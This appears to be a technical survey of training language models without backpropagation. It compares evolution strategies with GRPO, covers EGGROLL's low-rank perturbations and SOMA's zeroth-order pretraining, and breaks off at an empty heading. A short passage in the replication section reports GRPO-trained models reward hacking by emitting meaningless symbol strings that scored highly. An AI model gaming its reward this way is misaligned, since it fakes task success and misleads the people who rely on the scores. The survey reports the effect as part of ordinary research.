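Sending only the changes to the weights makes transfers faster. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, a vendor's account, describes how the coding company Cursor samples on three or four clusters around the world, using weights that are minutes out of date. Compression reduces the size of the transfers by about 98%. With the same reduction, *AuroraRL*'s 128 seconds would fall to under three. Low-rank adapters, which Thinking Machines found sufficient for reinforcement learning, are also quick to send.

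### Making training data by inference

The samplers and the trainer don't have to run at the same time. In rejection sampling, a model generates many answers to each question, a program keeps the correct ones, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on those as if they were ordinary text. Expert iteration repeats this, using the improved model to generate the next set. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers.

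All three separate sampling from training more cleanly than GRPO does. Inference machines can produce the data anywhere, months in advance, and staleness doesn't matter when the teacher is a different model. For example, Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-1 project collected two million answers that contributors had generated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

To make part of its fine-tuning data, *Olmo 3* generated up to 16 answers to each programming problem with QwQ-32B and kept those that passed a set of tests. This produced about 467,000 examples. Generating a token with QwQ-32B, the teacher, takes 64 billion operations. Training the 7-billion-weight student on that token twice, as *Olmo 3* did, takes 84 billion. If half the answers passed, sampling would account for about 60% of the arithmetic, or 25% if the student were as large as the teacher.

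Imitation has limits, however. When the *Olmo 3* team fine-tuned an already distilled model on further answers from Qwen3-32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The same answers helped when the team paired each with a worse one from a tiny model and trained the student to prefer the better one, which raised the average to 72.9. Generating the worse answers is also inference and takes little compute, but learning from the pairs requires backpropagation.

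Rejection sampling also discards wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that kept only the highest-scoring rollouts and found that it could do significantly worse than one that kept both good and bad rollouts. In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and learns from the teacher's judgment of them. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that this method needs samples from the current student, so it tolerates little lag between sampling and training.

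### How much a pass or fail teaches

A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, reaching that maximum only when the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the score carries 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always a predictable failure.

Each round of INTELLECT-2 had 4,096 rollouts, so its pass/fail scores carried at most 512 bytes of information. At 6,000 tokens per rollout, the samplers would have generated about 25 million tokens to produce those scores. In pretraining, every token provides information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage capacity for each token of its training data. By that rough standard, a token of pretraining text could provide about 18,000 times as much information as a token of such a rollout.

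*bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives two reasons why reinforcement learning gains little information per unit of computation. Each sample requires a whole rollout, so a given amount of computation produces few samples, and for most of training each sample carries little information. Faster inference hardware helps only with the first problem.

Partial credit, such as the fraction of tests a program passes, would carry more information than a pass-or-fail score. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against it because a model could earn partial credit by memorizing the public tests. The *Olmo 3* team tried both.

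Despite this weak signal, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 3% to 33% in the run that Iso and colleagues started from a base model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the success of such a weak signal as a puzzle. A likely explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model most of the necessary mathematics, and choosing among habits it already has takes far fewer bits than learning them. This explanation also fits the success of small adapters, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends for reinforcement learning because each rollout provides only about one bit.

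Methods without a backward pass would have to learn from the same scores, so their signal is no stronger. But backpropagation computes exactly how each weight affects the probabilities of the sampled tokens, so the noise comes from the choice of rollouts, with no additional noise from choosing a random direction in weight space.

### How small can the trainer be?

Discarding more rollouts further reduces the trainer's share of the arithmetic. If the trainer used one rollout in a hundred, sampling would account for 97% of it. But memory sets a lower limit on the trainer's size. A trainer usually stores the weights, a 32-bit copy of them, their gradients and Adam's running averages, which together take 16 bytes per weight. Training all the weights of a 32-billion-weight model therefore takes 512 GB, not counting activations. The *Olmo 3* team gave its trainer roughly the fewest machines that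 could hold the model, and the trainer was still idle most of the time. Training only an adapter would take much less memory.

GRPO still needs a machine that can run the backward pass. Someone with only sampling hardware could generate and score any number of rollouts, but the model's weights would stay the same. The alternatives are to replace the gradient step with evolution strategies, or to keep the weights frozen and let the model learn from its rollouts in the prompt. The effect of a rule that restricts training depends heavily on whether it counts the sampling as well as the update.

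## Can evolution strategies replace gradient-based reinforcement learning?

Evolution strategies (ES) can largely replace gradient-based reinforcement learning on math and puzzle tasks whose answers a program can check. Several teams have used ES to train language models with up to 32 billion weights without a backward pass, using the same kind of scores as GRPO, a gradient-based method. In the first results, ES did much better than GRPO. In later comparisons, GRPO usually did better when the model had one attempt at each problem, and ES did better when the model had many.

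### One update

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to all the weights of models with billions of weights. They simplified the method that Salimans and colleagues had used on small game-playing networks in 2017. One update has five steps:

1. Draw 30 random seeds. Each seed generates a direction with one Gaussian entry for every weight.
2. For each seed, add 0.001 times its direction to the weights, one layer at a time.
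3. Let the altered model answer 200 training problems, always choosing the most probable next token, and average the scores. Then subtract the same perturbation to restore the weights.
4. Subtract the mean of the 30 averages from each one and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Multiply each direction by its standardized score, average the 30 products, and add 0.0005 times the result to the weights.

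If the copies solve 100 problems on average with a standard deviation of 10, a copy that solves 110 gets a weight of +1 and a copy that solves 90 gets −1. The update moves the model towards the first copy's perturbation and away from the second's. With these settings, an update changes a typical parameter by about 0.00009, less than a tenth the size of the perturbations.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout equal credit, while ES scores the whole model and doesn't need to divide credit among tokens. The score can come from any program that returns a number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES with a score that compares a model's answer to a question with what the model says, when asked separately, about what it knows. The paper argues that standard backpropagation can't optimize this score directly because the two answers come from separate inputs. But a policy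 gradient could give both rollouts the same joint score, so ES is probably just more convenient here.

ES also needs less arithmetic and communication. A rollout takes about 2N operations per token with ES and 8N with GRPO, if the trainer uses every rollout, so ES can run four times as many rollouts with the same number of operations. As in Salimans and colleagues' system, the machines exchange only seeds and scores, which here amount to a few hundred bytes per update, though each machine has to regenerate all 30 directions.

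In exchange, ES discards most of the information in the scores. The 30 copies produce 6,000 rollouts per update, and GRPO could learn from each pass or fail separately. ES reduces them to 30 averages, which carry at most about 230 bits, compared with up to 6,000 for the separate results. The random directions in weight space add further noise.

### Results on models of up to 14 billion weights

Qiu and colleagues mainly tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 17 from 41, 49 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). Each ES run used 500 updates and 3 million rollouts (30 × 200 × 500), or 15,000 attempts at each training problem. The reinforcement learning runs used the same number of rollouts. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 other puzzles. For reinforcement learning, it gives the result of the best of five PPO and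 GRPO variants for each model.

| Model | Before training | Best PPO or GRPO variant | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
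| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES won on every model using a single group of settings. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for the older PPO and GRPO programs. The newer GRPO programs were usually the strongest competitors, but they were run with default settings for math, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

They also compared how much results vary between runs when training the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. Over four runs, the standard deviation of the final score was 0.004 or 0.008 for ES, depending on the settings, and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. They report that GRPO varied 15.5 times as much, which is the largest GRPO figure divided by the smaller ES figure. Dividing the smallest GRPO figure by the larger ES figure gives a factor of about five.

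In the same experiment, GRPO sometimes got a high score with short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. ES never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES resists such reward hacking because it moves the model in a direction only if nearby models also score well. That is plausible, but the experiment used two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it is weak evidence about reward hacking in general.

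On competition math, ES roughly matched reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, depending on the saved version of the model. Three models that other teams had trained with PPO or GRPO scored 78.0% to 80.6%. Qiu and colleagues chose which saved versions to report based on scores on the test benchmarks, which somewhat favors ES.

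Two puzzle tasks had no reinforcement learning baseline. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights rose from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of inferring a rule from a few colored grids. A 3-billion-weight model rose from about 2% to 66–70% on four-by-four Sudoku. The Sudoku run took 2,500 updates, each running 32 copies of the model on 800 puzzles, for a total of 64 million rollouts.

### Low-rank perturbations

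Qiu and colleagues' program must rewrite the whole model for every copy, which limits how many copies it can test. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes EGGROLL, a method that tests thousands of copies in one batch.

If each text in a batch has its own perturbed copy of the model, the chip cannot read a weight matrix once and use it for every text. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and 1,024 copies, it has to read 17 billion weights instead of 17 million, and it uses each weight in only one multiplication.

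EGGROLL builds each perturbation E from two thin random matrices, as E = ABᵀ/√r. A and B have r columns each, and r can be as small as 1. For a row of inputs u and a perturbation size σ (the ε of earlier sections), the layer's output is

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

The first term is the same matrix product as in ordinary inference, so M needs to be read only once for all copies. Only the second term differs between copies. With r = 1, uB is a single number, and the second term takes about 8,200 multiplications, compared with 17 million for uMᵀ.

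We can check the formula on the two-by-two layer from the section on inference chips, where M has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), and u = (2, 1), so uMᵀ = (4, 3). Let A = (1, −1), B = (1, 1) and σ = 0.1. Then uB = 3, the second term is 0.1 × 3 × (1, −1) = (0.3, −0.3), and the output is (4.3, 2.7). We get the same output if we first build the perturbed matrix, with rows (1.1, 2.1) and (−0.1, 2.9), and then multiply u by its transpose.

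EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the throughput of plain batch inference, and with large populations it trained more than 100 times as fast as ES with full matrices. Infer-ZO also sends perturbations through a serving engine as adapters, but it tests one direction per step, while EGGROLL can give every rollout its own. EGGROLL's perturbations are low-rank, but their sum can have a much higher rank. Adding 1,024 different rank-one matrices can produce a matrix of rank 1,024, and the populations in the EGGROLL experiments were large enough for full-rank updates. On 16 small control and game tasks, EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two, so low-rank perturbations don't seem to harm learning.

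### How small the perturbations have to be

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* proves that the average ES update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights d grows, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A Gaussian direction in d dimensions has a length of about √d, so the perturbed model lies about σ√d away from the original. The condition makes this distance shrink to zero, and a smooth score is nearly linear over short distances. If σ shrinks only as fast as 1/√d, some of the score's higher-order terms still affect the update. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit on some smooth functions.

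Low-rank perturbations also need the curvature to change slowly from place to place. If its rate of change falls in proportion to 1/√d, for example, σ has to shrink faster than 1/d^(3/4).

For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and Qiu and colleagues' σ of 0.001 is about 84 times as large. That doesn't show 0.001 is too large, because the theorem describes a limit and leaves out constants that depend on the model. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly on a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation correctly predicted 90% of the cases in which a perturbation changed the model's top choice of token. At 0.004, it predicted only 47%. The usual setting of 0.001 therefore seems to be near the upper end of the range where the model responds almost linearly.

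The theorem covers only the average update over all possible directions. It doesn't bound the noise from testing only a few directions, so it can't explain why small populations work.

### Equal time, unequal batches

EGGROLL's main comparisons with GRPO used RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO after training for the same length of time on one GPU. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when training a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs.

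Recurrent models suit ES unusually well. RWKV keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, while a transformer stores results for each one, so RWKV leaves memory for many more rollouts. In the Countdown test, EGGROLL ran 1,024 rollouts at a time on the GPU and GRPO ran 64, presumably because GRPO also needed memory for training.

If each update used one such batch, EGGROLL learned from about 630,000 rollouts (618 updates) and GRPO from about 59,000 (915 updates). On GSM8K, the same calculation gives 2.1 million rollouts for EGGROLL and 87,000 for GRPO. EGGROLL did better because it generated far more rollouts in the same time, even though it probably learned less from each one. This is an advantage on hardware built for inference. The advantage would be smaller if GRPO trained an adapter, which would free much of the memory, or sampled on separate machines.

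*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports that evolution strategies perform similarly to GRPO on Qwen transformers. This result is more relevant to most current language models than the RWKV result, and it suggests that much of evolution strategies' lead on RWKV came from the architecture.

In the paper's hardest test, an RWKV model with 14 billion weights trained on competition math for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its score rose from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025. AIME has 30 questions, so these gains equal about five and eight more correct answers. On HMMT 2025, a harder contest, its score rose only from 11% to 13%.

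According to the paper, there is no GRPO baseline at this size because Adam needs too much memory. But at 16 bytes per weight, the training state takes 224 GB, which 32 data-center GPUs can hold if the software splits it across them. The problem was probably the training setup rather than GRPO itself.

EGGROLL can also train a model in the number format it will run in. Rounding a 7-billion-weight RWKV model to 8-bit integers left it unable to solve any of the GSM8K problems in the test. EGGROLL was then used to train the rounded model to match the original's token probabilities, and the model gradually became able to solve some of the problems again. Such training could be useful for integer-only inference chips.

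### Attempts to replicate the lead

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using Qiu and colleagues' ES program. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of math problems, and GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight cases. Most of the gaps were about 4 points or less. The largest was for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on Countdown, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%.

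Qiu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same task and reported 14.9% for the best GRPO variant and 16.8% for ES. Abdi and colleagues' ES result is close to that, but their GRPO result is more than twice as high. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, both scores rose, but GRPO's rose more. Abdi and colleagues report the best score reached during training, which raises both numbers, and their evaluation may differ in other ways. Even so, weak GRPO baselines probably explain a good part of ES's original lead.

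In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods equal computation. ES used 32 copies and GRPO used eight rollouts per question, because ES takes 2N operations per token and GRPO takes 8N. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on harder math. The table shows the chance of a correct answer in one attempt and of at least one correct answer in 32, averaged over six tasks for the first three models and four math tests for the fourth.

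| Model | One attempt: before | GRPO | ES | 32 attempts: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5 billion | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

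With one attempt, GRPO's gain was larger than ES's on all four models, and ES made the 7-billion-weight Qwen model slightly worse. With 32 attempts, ES did better than GRPO on all four.

### One attempt or many

The likely reason is that GRPO makes successful rollouts more probable, so it most often reinforces the correct solutions a model already samples most often. Repeated updates therefore concentrate the model on a few ways of solving each problem, and rarer correct solutions disappear. Ba and colleagues found that the randomness of one model's token choices fell substantially during training with GRPO but changed little with ES.

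In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and led with more attempts. ES preserved variety while still teaching the model to solve new problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with ES solved 56 problems that the original model had failed, and failed 15 that the original had solved. The model trained with reinforcement learning gained 33 and lost 49.

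The advantage is also useful when no program can identify the correct answer. When Hayes and colleagues took the most common answer from many attempts, ES again overtook reinforcement learning. However, their comparisons on harder math at 7 billion weights and above used reinforcement learning models released by other teams, so the training differed in more than the method.

Some of the scores for 32 attempts are poor measures of reasoning. GPQA, one of Ba and colleagues' six tasks, is a science test with four options per question. Before training, the smallest Qwen model answered 21.4% of the questions correctly in a single attempt, which is below chance, and 94.4% correctly at least once in 32 attempts. Random guessing would score even higher with 32 attempts. Open-ended math problems are a fairer test, and ES still leads on most of those, but by a smaller margin.

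Using the two methods in turn can combine their advantages. On the harder math, Ba and colleagues ran ES for half the training and GRPO for the other half. The model scored 52.3% with one attempt, close to GRPO alone, and 79.2% with 32 attempts, above ES alone. The GRPO half still needs backpropagation.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

Thirty directions are very few for a model with billions of weights. The best-supported explanation for why so few are enough is still that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension, so most movement perpendicular to the gradient is harmless.

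Ba and colleagues found that larger models may need even fewer copies. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on GSM8K with 8 to 64 copies per update. After 300 updates, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the training score by 0.035 for the model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.005 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.003 for the one with 3 billion. But the largest model scored about 0.9 out of 1 early in training, so it had little to gain from extra copies. A harder task would test the trend better.

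They also found no benefit from testing directions in opposite pairs, even though pairing helps in MeZO, where both models process the same text. When two perturbed models write their own answers, the answers can diverge after a few tokens, which leaves much less shared noise to cancel.

A more radical explanation is that good models are common near the pretrained one. *Neural Thickets* measured how often a random perturbation of size 0.001 improves a Qwen 2.5 model on a task. The share of perturbations that helped rose steadily as model size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Most of the improved models got better at one task and worse at others.

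If useful perturbations are that common, repeated updates may be unnecessary. Gan and Isola tested this with RandOpt, which tries up to 5,000 random perturbations, keeps the 50 best models and combines their answers by voting. On most tasks it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with equal training computation. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, RandOpt reached 63.6% on Countdown, close to the 61.2% that Qiu and colleagues got from 500 ES updates. The perturbed models can all run at once, and one Countdown run took 3.2 minutes on 200 GPUs.

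The comparison favors RandOpt because it uses 50 votes per question, while the PPO and GRPO models answer once. In one Countdown test where every method used voting, the other methods reached about 79%, roughly equal to RandOpt. Many of the gains also come from better formatting. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 points from putting answers in the expected format and 12.3 points from solving problems it had previously got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain on this test also came from formatting.

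Dufour and colleagues then obtained similar gains without changing any weights. For each copy of the model, they added a fixed random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary, so the copies differed only in which tokens they favored. They kept the best copies and combined their answers by vote. On MATH-500, this raised OLMo 3's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of weight perturbations. Voting over ordinary random samples, without any selection, reached 77.7%.

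This removes most of the support that RandOpt's scores gave to the idea that experts are abundant near the pretrained weights, although Dufour and colleagues don't rule the idea out. Voting can't explain the gains from ES, however, because an ES run ends with one model that answers each question once. Better formatting could still explain them, especially on Countdown, where most of the models start below 10%.

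### Drift and forgetting

ES moves a model much farther from its starting point than GRPO does. Ba and colleagues measured distances 41 to 44 times as large, and Abdi and colleagues measured distances about 1,000 times as large after 500 updates. Almost all of this movement is noise. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, 500 updates in random directions would change a typical weight by about 0.002, and the actual changes in most of their Countdown models looked nearly the same as a random walk. Ba and colleagues, citing *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), explain that the model moves randomly along directions that hardly affect the score.

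Those directions may still matter for other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO but fell by about 10% from its best value with ES. That decline continued after Countdown accuracy had leveled off at around 200 updates.

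Ba and colleagues found no such decline. After training on GSM8K, their three models' average single-attempt accuracy on five other tasks changed by −0.5 to +1.5 points. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted to its 200 training problems.

Another possible explanation is that the scores are standardized. Standardizing rescales the differences between the copies' scores to the same overall size at every update, even when the copies perform almost equally well and the differences are mostly luck. The updates therefore never get smaller, and the model keeps drifting just as fast after it has finished learning. If this is the cause, stopping early or lowering the learning rate should prevent much of the damage.

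Ba and colleagues also found that they could undo most of the smallest weight changes before accuracy on the training task dropped noticeably. They conclude that a small group of larger changes produces the improvement. Many of the largest were in normalization layers, which rescale the model's activations. This pattern may partly come from rounding. The largest changes they report, 0.0117 and 0.0156, equal 3/256 and 4/256 to four decimal places, and 1/256 is the gap between neighboring numbers just below 1 in a common 16-bit format. Normalization weights are often close to 1, so even a small update can round to a large step.

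### The largest model and the hardest task

The largest language model trained with ES in these studies is the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 used by Hayes and colleagues. The hardest tasks are probably the competition problems given to the 14-billion-weight RWKV model, which solved a third of AIME 2025 and 13% of HMMT 2025. GRPO-style training has gone considerably further with INTELLECT-3, which is more than three times as large as the Qwen model and scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, though other training also contributed to that score.

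All the language models in the ES studies are dense, meaning that they use every weight for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model such as INTELLECT-3, a small perturbation can send a token to different experts, which could make the scores change more abruptly and the updates noisier. It is also unclear how well ES would work on long tasks. It doesn't have to divide credit among thousands of steps, which should help, but every update has to wait for all the copies to finish, and if almost every score is zero, there is little to compare.

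## Can a language model be pretrained from scratch without backpropagation?

A small model can, but it ends up much worse than one of the same size trained with backpropagation. In the most thorough attempt so far, a model with 8.4 million weights trained for about 41,900 GPU-hours without backpropagation. A similar-sized model trained with backpropagation reached a far lower loss in 50 GPU-hours. Researchers have also trained larger networks without backpropagation, including one with 1.1 billion weights, but on a test too narrow to show whether the extra weights helped.

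### No good starting point

Pretraining is harder than fine-tuning because it starts from random weights. The model has to learn spelling, grammar and facts, which probably depend on many different combinations of weights, so many more directions in weight space are likely to matter than in fine-tuning.

*Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the simplest approach, which estimates gradients from pairs of losses as MeZO does, with backpropagation using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Each run trained a model with 355 million weights and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on web text. After the same number of steps, the backpropagation run had a loss below 3.0 nats per token. The other run stalled near 8.5 after the first few thousand steps.

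A loss of 3.0 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A loss of 8.5 raises that number to about 4,900. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the model with a loss of 8.5 had probably learned little more than which tokens are common.

Ma and colleagues blame the poor alignment between the estimate and the true gradient. The average cosine between them was about 0.00004 in pretraining, compared with 0.0009 when they fine-tuned a low-rank adapter with 790,000 weights for the same model. Poor alignment can't be the whole explanation, because these values depend only on the number of weights being trained, and MeZO fine-tuned all 13 billion weights of an OPT model with even worse alignment. A larger effective dimension in pretraining is a better explanation.

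The experiment also put the method at a large disadvantage by comparing training runs with equal numbers of steps. A MeZO-style step uses only two forward passes, while other attempts at pretraining use far more per update.

### A language model made of integers

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* used the largest population of any of these attempts. It trained a recurrent model from random weights with EGGROLL's low-rank perturbations. The model has six layers of width 256 and reads text one character at a time. All its weights are 8-bit integers, and it computes only with integers and lookup tables.

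The model has no activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps that ordinary networks need between layers. Its layers are nonlinear because their numbers have a limited range. A layer adds up its products in 32 bits and then converts the result to 8 bits, where the largest value is 127. A result of 90 stays at 90, but 200 becomes 127. This cutoff gives the layer a slope of zero for any result beyond the limit, which is a problem for backpropagation but not for evolution strategies.

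Weights in this format can't change by fractional amounts. According to the project page for *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, the program raises or lowers a weight by one step when the estimated update exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It keeps no running averages, so it uses no optimizer memory.

Each update used 16 sequences of text from MiniPile, a small mixed collection of documents, and advanced 100 characters through each one. With a population of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) perturbed copies, about 65,000 copies read each sequence. One update therefore processed about 105 million characters in total, but learned from only 1,600 characters of text. The project page reports a speed of 10 million characters per second on one H100, a data-center GPU. At that speed, an update takes about ten seconds.

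The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte. A model that gave all 256 possible bytes the same probability would score 8. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, scored 3.58. The integer model therefore typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 9.5%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.

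The population had to be large. A population of two, comparable to MeZO, did much worse on the same data. An earlier version of the experiment reached 3.41 with 2¹⁸ copies, so the last fourfold increase seems to have helped very little.

This result shows that evolution strategies can train a model that backpropagation would have difficulty training, and that more computation can help a model learn more from a fixed amount of text. It doesn't show that evolution strategies train language models better than backpropagation does, because the baseline was weak. The transformer was trained in tiny batches with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which usually trains transformers much less well than Adam. It also had under 1% of the GPU time that evolution strategies used, and a normal training run would have put the rest toward more text, a bigger model or a better optimizer.

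The factor of 180 probably also understates the difference in arithmetic. If the transformer read 1,600 characters per update, backpropagation took the equivalent of 4,800 forward passes over a character, compared with 105 million for the population, a ratio of about 22,000. A GPU is mostly idle on such a small batch, so most of the transformer's GPU-hours were wasted.

### Splitting the model to reduce the noise

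Chaubard and colleagues designed a model, SOMA, to suit zeroth-order training. The noise in a zeroth-order estimate grows with the number of weights that change together, so they split the model into separate experts and trained each one alone.

They first trained a small starting model, an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), for 1,000 updates. They then sorted 100 billion bytes of educational web text into clusters by topic, one for each expert. In the main version, which has 256 experts, each expert began as a copy of the starting model and trained on its own cluster, on its own GPU, without exchanging anything with the others. To make a prediction, a program uses the first 256 bytes of a text to choose up to four experts whose clusters match it best, then averages their probabilities.

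The estimate for each weight includes a random term for every other weight that affects the same loss. Giving each expert its own loss removes the terms from other experts' weights. With N experts of equal size, this reduces the relative variance from (M − 1)/n to (M/N − 1)/n, or by a factor of about N.

The forward passes cost the same in total, since evaluating two half-size experts takes about as much arithmetic as evaluating one full-size model.

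Chaubard and colleagues tested this with four experts, training each on either its own loss or the sum of all four losses. Everything else was the same, including the starting weights, data and perturbations. Separate losses reduced the variance by a factor of 4.02, where the formula predicts 4.00. After 1,000 updates, they also lowered the test loss by 0.035 nats per byte, with similar results in all three repetitions. The benefit almost vanished late in training. After 4 million updates, another 10,000 with separate losses improved the test loss by only 0.0002.

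The main comparison used models with about 8.4 million weights and about 150 GPU-hours on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards. Chaubard and colleagues also ran their own version of EGGROLL that used ordinary floating-point numbers.

| Model | Directions per update | Updates | Test loss, nats per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 64 | 65,000 per expert | 1.76 |
| Undivided | 64 | 30,000 | 2.00 |
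| Undivided | 256 | 1,320 | 2.11 |
| Undivided | 1,024 | 839 | 2.00 |
| Undivided, EGGROLL | about a million copies | 7,400 | 2.21 |

The undivided model reached the same loss with 839 accurate updates as with 30,000 noisy ones. This fits the earlier calculation that the number of directions per update hardly changes the total computation.

Only part of the two-expert model's lead comes from lower variance. It also completed more than twice as many updates per GPU-hour, because the smaller experts ran more efficiently and didn't have to wait for each other. After 30,000 updates per expert, its loss was 1.87, which left about half of its lead over the undivided model. Some of the remaining lead may come from the data. Each expert had its own batch, so the pair saw twice as much text per update, and each could specialize in its own topics.

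The learning rates may not have been ideal either. In a shorter experiment, Chaubard and colleagues tuned both designs equally and repeated the search three times. The two-expert model did better every time, by 0.04 nats per byte on average. But both designs did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, which was half the initial rate of the undivided models in the table, so an even lower rate might have helped both.

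### The same models with backpropagation

An appendix to the SOMA paper compares these models with LSTMs of about the same size trained by backpropagation. The losses below are in nats per byte on a separate validation set, so they differ slightly from the test losses above.

| Experts | 50 GPU-hours, loss values | 50 GPU-hours, backpropagation | 100 GPU-hours, loss values | 100 GPU-hours, backpropagation |
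|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 2.09 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 1.18 |

At 100 GPU-hours, the undivided model typically assigned the correct next byte a probability of 13% without backpropagation and 36% with it. Splitting the model in two raised the probability to 16% without backpropagation but slightly lowered it with backpropagation. Backpropagation computes exact gradients, so there is no perturbation noise to remove, and splitting only prevents the experts from learning together. SOMA therefore makes training less noisy but reduces how much the model could learn.

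More computation didn't close the gap. A version with 256 experts had a validation loss of 1.71 after about 41,900 GPU-hours. Backpropagation had a far lower loss after 50 GPU-hours, less than 1/800 of the time. The exact ratio is unreliable because the hardware and training settings differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Chaubard and colleagues say their results show no advantage over backpropagation.

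Zeroth-order training can do better than the factor of 800, because 256 experts turned out to be an inefficient choice. A much smaller model, with eight experts and 272,000 weights, reached a loss of 1.69 in about 1,070 GPU-hours by using 1,024 directions per update. That is still more than 21 times the GPU-hours backpropagation needed to reach a much lower loss. The 256-expert model had 31 times as many weights and trained for 39 times as long, yet its loss was slightly higher than the smaller model's. Extra weights would normally let a model learn more, but here the training method seems to have been the limit.

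Noise is one likely reason. After 10,000 updates, the variance of the 256-expert model's gradient estimates was 268 times the squared length of the gradient, even with only 32,900 weights per expert. Another reason is that each expert was trained on only its own small share of the text, which it had gone through about 700 times by the end of the run.

SOMA also uses an exact derivative for its output layer, which turns the network's last activations, h, into a probability for each possible byte. The derivative is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, multiplied by h. For example, if the model gave "e" a probability of 0.2 and "e" was correct, the error for "e" is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. A program can compute this derivative after an ordinary forward pass, without working back through the rest of the network.

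The output layer has only about 8,200 weights per expert in the undivided, two-expert and eight-expert models compared above, but in a separate test with backpropagation, a model did much worse when its output layer was random and frozen. In the 256-expert version, all the experts share one output layer, which learned by this rule during the first 1,000 updates and then stayed fixed. The rule requires an inference chip to return the activations h as well as the loss, so SOMA doesn't quite train on loss values alone.

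### Larger networks on easier tests

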